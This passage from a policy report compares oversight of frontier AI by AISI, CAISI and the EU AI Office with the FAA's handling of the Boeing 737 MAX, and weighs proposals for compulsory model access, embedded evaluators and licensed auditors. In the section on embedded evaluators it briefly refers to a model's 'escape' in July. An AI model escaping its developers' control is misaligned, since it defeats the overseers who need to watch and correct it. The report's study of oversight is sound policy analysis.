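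- **The FAA relied on Boeing's staff.** US law lets the agency appoint a manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. A few dozen officials oversaw about 1,500 such people at Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that weaknesses in this system had hindered oversight of the plane.
- **The information was scattered.** An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system. Officials saw parts of it in separate documents and did not appreciate how they fitted together.
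- **Boeing kept a bad result to itself.** The House of Representatives transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- **Boeing misled the officials who set pilot training.** In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them about MCAS. Pilots' manuals therefore left the system out. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two whom prosecutors had charged.

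Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the system. According to the House committee, the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. After the first crash, the FAA's analysis estimated that up to 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

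| | FAA and the 737 MAX | AI Office | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to documents | Yes, before approval | Yes, but disputed for unreleased models | No |
| Power over the product | Refuse approval or ground the fleet | Order a restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Who does most of the testing | Boeing, partly through staff acting for the FAA | Developers and their chosen evaluators | Developers, though the institutes run their own tests |
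| People overseeing | A few dozen for Boeing's delegated staff | Just over 40 in the AI safety unit | About 200 staff at AISI, perhaps 30 at CAISI |
| Penalty for misleading officials | Criminal prosecution and fines | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | None under the access agreements |

The 737 MAX is strong evidence that legal authority is not enough. The FAA could have demanded every document about MCAS, but its staff didn't know what to ask for, and the people who did know worked for Boeing. An AI regulator with legal powers but few engineers could make the same mistake. Its job would probably be harder, because AI lacks the agreed tests that aviation has had for decades.

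Legal powers still had some effect in this case. Because Boeing had a duty to be truthful with the FAA, prosecutors could punish the deception, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. The FAA also grounded the plane for 20 months. In response, Congress gave the FAA more control in 2020, including over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. AISI has no comparable way to punish a developer that withholds a test result.

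The comparison is also weaker because the FAA had to approve the plane, which gave Boeing a reason to make approval as quick and easy as possible. AISI and CAISI don't approve models, so a developer gains less by misleading them. A regulator that could block a model's release would have more influence over developers, but they would also have more reason to hide things from it.

### Proposals for Britain

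On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical ability but said it was disconnected from regulatory action. In 2024 the institute had wanted AISI itself to have some of these powers, so the new proposal would separate the testers from the regulator more than the earlier one.

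That separation could let AISI's engineers go on discussing weaknesses with developers without also deciding whether to fine them. But the regulator would then need its own staff or guaranteed access to AISI's findings, and if developers expected AISI to pass everything on, they might become as careful with it as with the regulator.

In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with AI's effect on people's rights, a much broader subject than dangerous abilities in frontier models. A single regulator might be better placed than AISI to examine subjects like bias, which ministers took out of AISI's remit in 2025. It would also have many other duties, and the committee's proposal doesn't settle whether the regulator should be able to demand unreleased models.

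Neither proposal would have fully solved the problem of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so a law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. A broader law could cover any model that might endanger people in Britain, but the government would have to enforce it against a company that was complying with a White House request. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to "count even on its allies" for access, according to the Oxford Martin School.

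### Proposals for the United States

The American companies are subject to American law, so legal powers for CAISI would be easier to enforce. Most of the proposals in Congress would not grant CAISI these powers.

| Proposal | What it would create | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A legal basis for CAISI, up to $20 million a year, and a study of moving it out of NIST | No duty to hand over models |
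| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million for CAISI, a new place within the Commerce Department, and power to license private auditors | A licensed auditor, whose advice they could ignore |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |

The first proposal is the bill that passed the House science committee in the summer. Transformer reports that its main effect would be to give CAISI's current work more stability, and that the study would consider whether CAISI needs more authority. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has its own security expertise, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The second proposal is a draft that has not been introduced as a bill. It has almost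 no chance in this Congress because most Democrats opposed a provision that would have overridden state AI laws.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the third on 24 September (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Maximum fines for a single violation would total about $91 million over a year. That would hurt a small developer far more than it would Google, whereas the EU's percentage-based fines grow with the company.

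Establishing CAISI in law would reduce political control over it more than its dependence on industry. A White House could still change CAISI's priorities but would find it harder to remove its functions, and Congress could require it to publish. Without that requirement, even a well-funded CAISI with full access could again be told to stop publishing, as it was in June 2026.

The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration about its treatment of Anthropic gave another reason for legislation. In their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, they argued that testing frontier models "requires a statutory framework" so that companies could know the rules, present technical evidence and appeal. Companies might welcome those protections. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes that in the summer the head of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated oversight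 body for frontier AI, and cites a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator.

### Objections to compulsory access

One objection to legal powers is that they would damage the trust that made the 2025 safeguard tests possible. A company that fears a fine might send every answer through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. Early experience in Europe offers some evidence against this. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the first requests did not go to every developer, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Christoph adds that companies that signed the code of practice can expect fewer demands than those that didn't, such as Meta, so a regulator can use its powers to reward openness.

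That evidence is limited, because outsiders cannot compare what the companies told the Commission before and after August. The 737 MAX case also shows that a close relationship is valuable only if officials can check what companies tell them.

Compulsory access could also be slower. The Commission sent its second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about ten weeks after its first requests, and it still had not announced a test of any model. AISI can start testing as soon as a willing developer supplies a model. But voluntary access is fast only when the developer cooperates, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. A law could set a minimum testing time, which would protect testers from last-minute deliveries but could delay releases. Charnock and colleagues accept that longer tests take up developers' staff time and could disrupt their schedules.

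The strongest objection to legal powers of access is that the companies can leave. A developer will obey a country's law only if selling there is worth more than the cost of obeying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU market is worth 50 units to a developer, the British market 10, and the cost of a compulsory test 20, including delay and trouble with its own government. The developer would take the test to stay in the EU but would leave Britain. If Britain and the EU accepted the same test, the developer would have a reason to stay in both, because one test costing 20 would give it access to markets worth 60.

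This makes British powers much more useful alongside European ones than alone. It also suggests a limit to European power, since obeying it also angers Washington. Fortune (2026) reports that large EU fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

Companies have offered voluntary alternatives. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

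Embedded evaluators could solve a problem the AI Act leaves open. They could watch a model while the company was still training and testing it, and might notice an escape like July's as it happened. They could also ask for information when they saw something odd, which the FAA's officials could rarely do.

Evaluators working inside a company would be easier to capture than AISI's testers, because they would share offices with the developer's staff and need the company's continued consent to be there. Their independence would depend on whether the company could choose or dismiss them, whether they could publish without its approval, and whether they could go straight to a government. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Officials would be harder for a company to dismiss, but they would face the same social pressures.

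The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors instead. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it calls for stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could look across a company's records, whereas AISI usually sees one model at a time. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, as banks could when choosing credit rating agencies.

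*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a version with more government control. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators and check whether they achieved those outcomes. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to develop better testing technology. A regulator licensed in several countries could use the same tests in all of them, which would lower the cost of complying with several laws. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee, but the proposal would bind Anthropic more than the accord does.

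| Arrangement | Can the company refuse? | Who chooses the testers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary tests | Yes | The government | No protection if access ends |
| AI Office evaluations | Only by risking a fine | The Commission | Few staff, and unclear reach before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, by ending the pledge | Probably the company | Close daily contact with its staff |
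| White House accord | Yes | Probably the company | No legal penalty for a weak audit |
| Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators | No | The company, from a government list | Regulators compete for the companies they oversee |

Licensing works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a lenient one. It would need people who could test some of the same models themselves and compare the results, which AISI and CAISI already know how to do. These testers would also need the right to access the models, so a market of private regulators would not remove the need for government access. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been arguing for industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). A government without its own testers would have little basis for judging whether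 those standards were strict enough.
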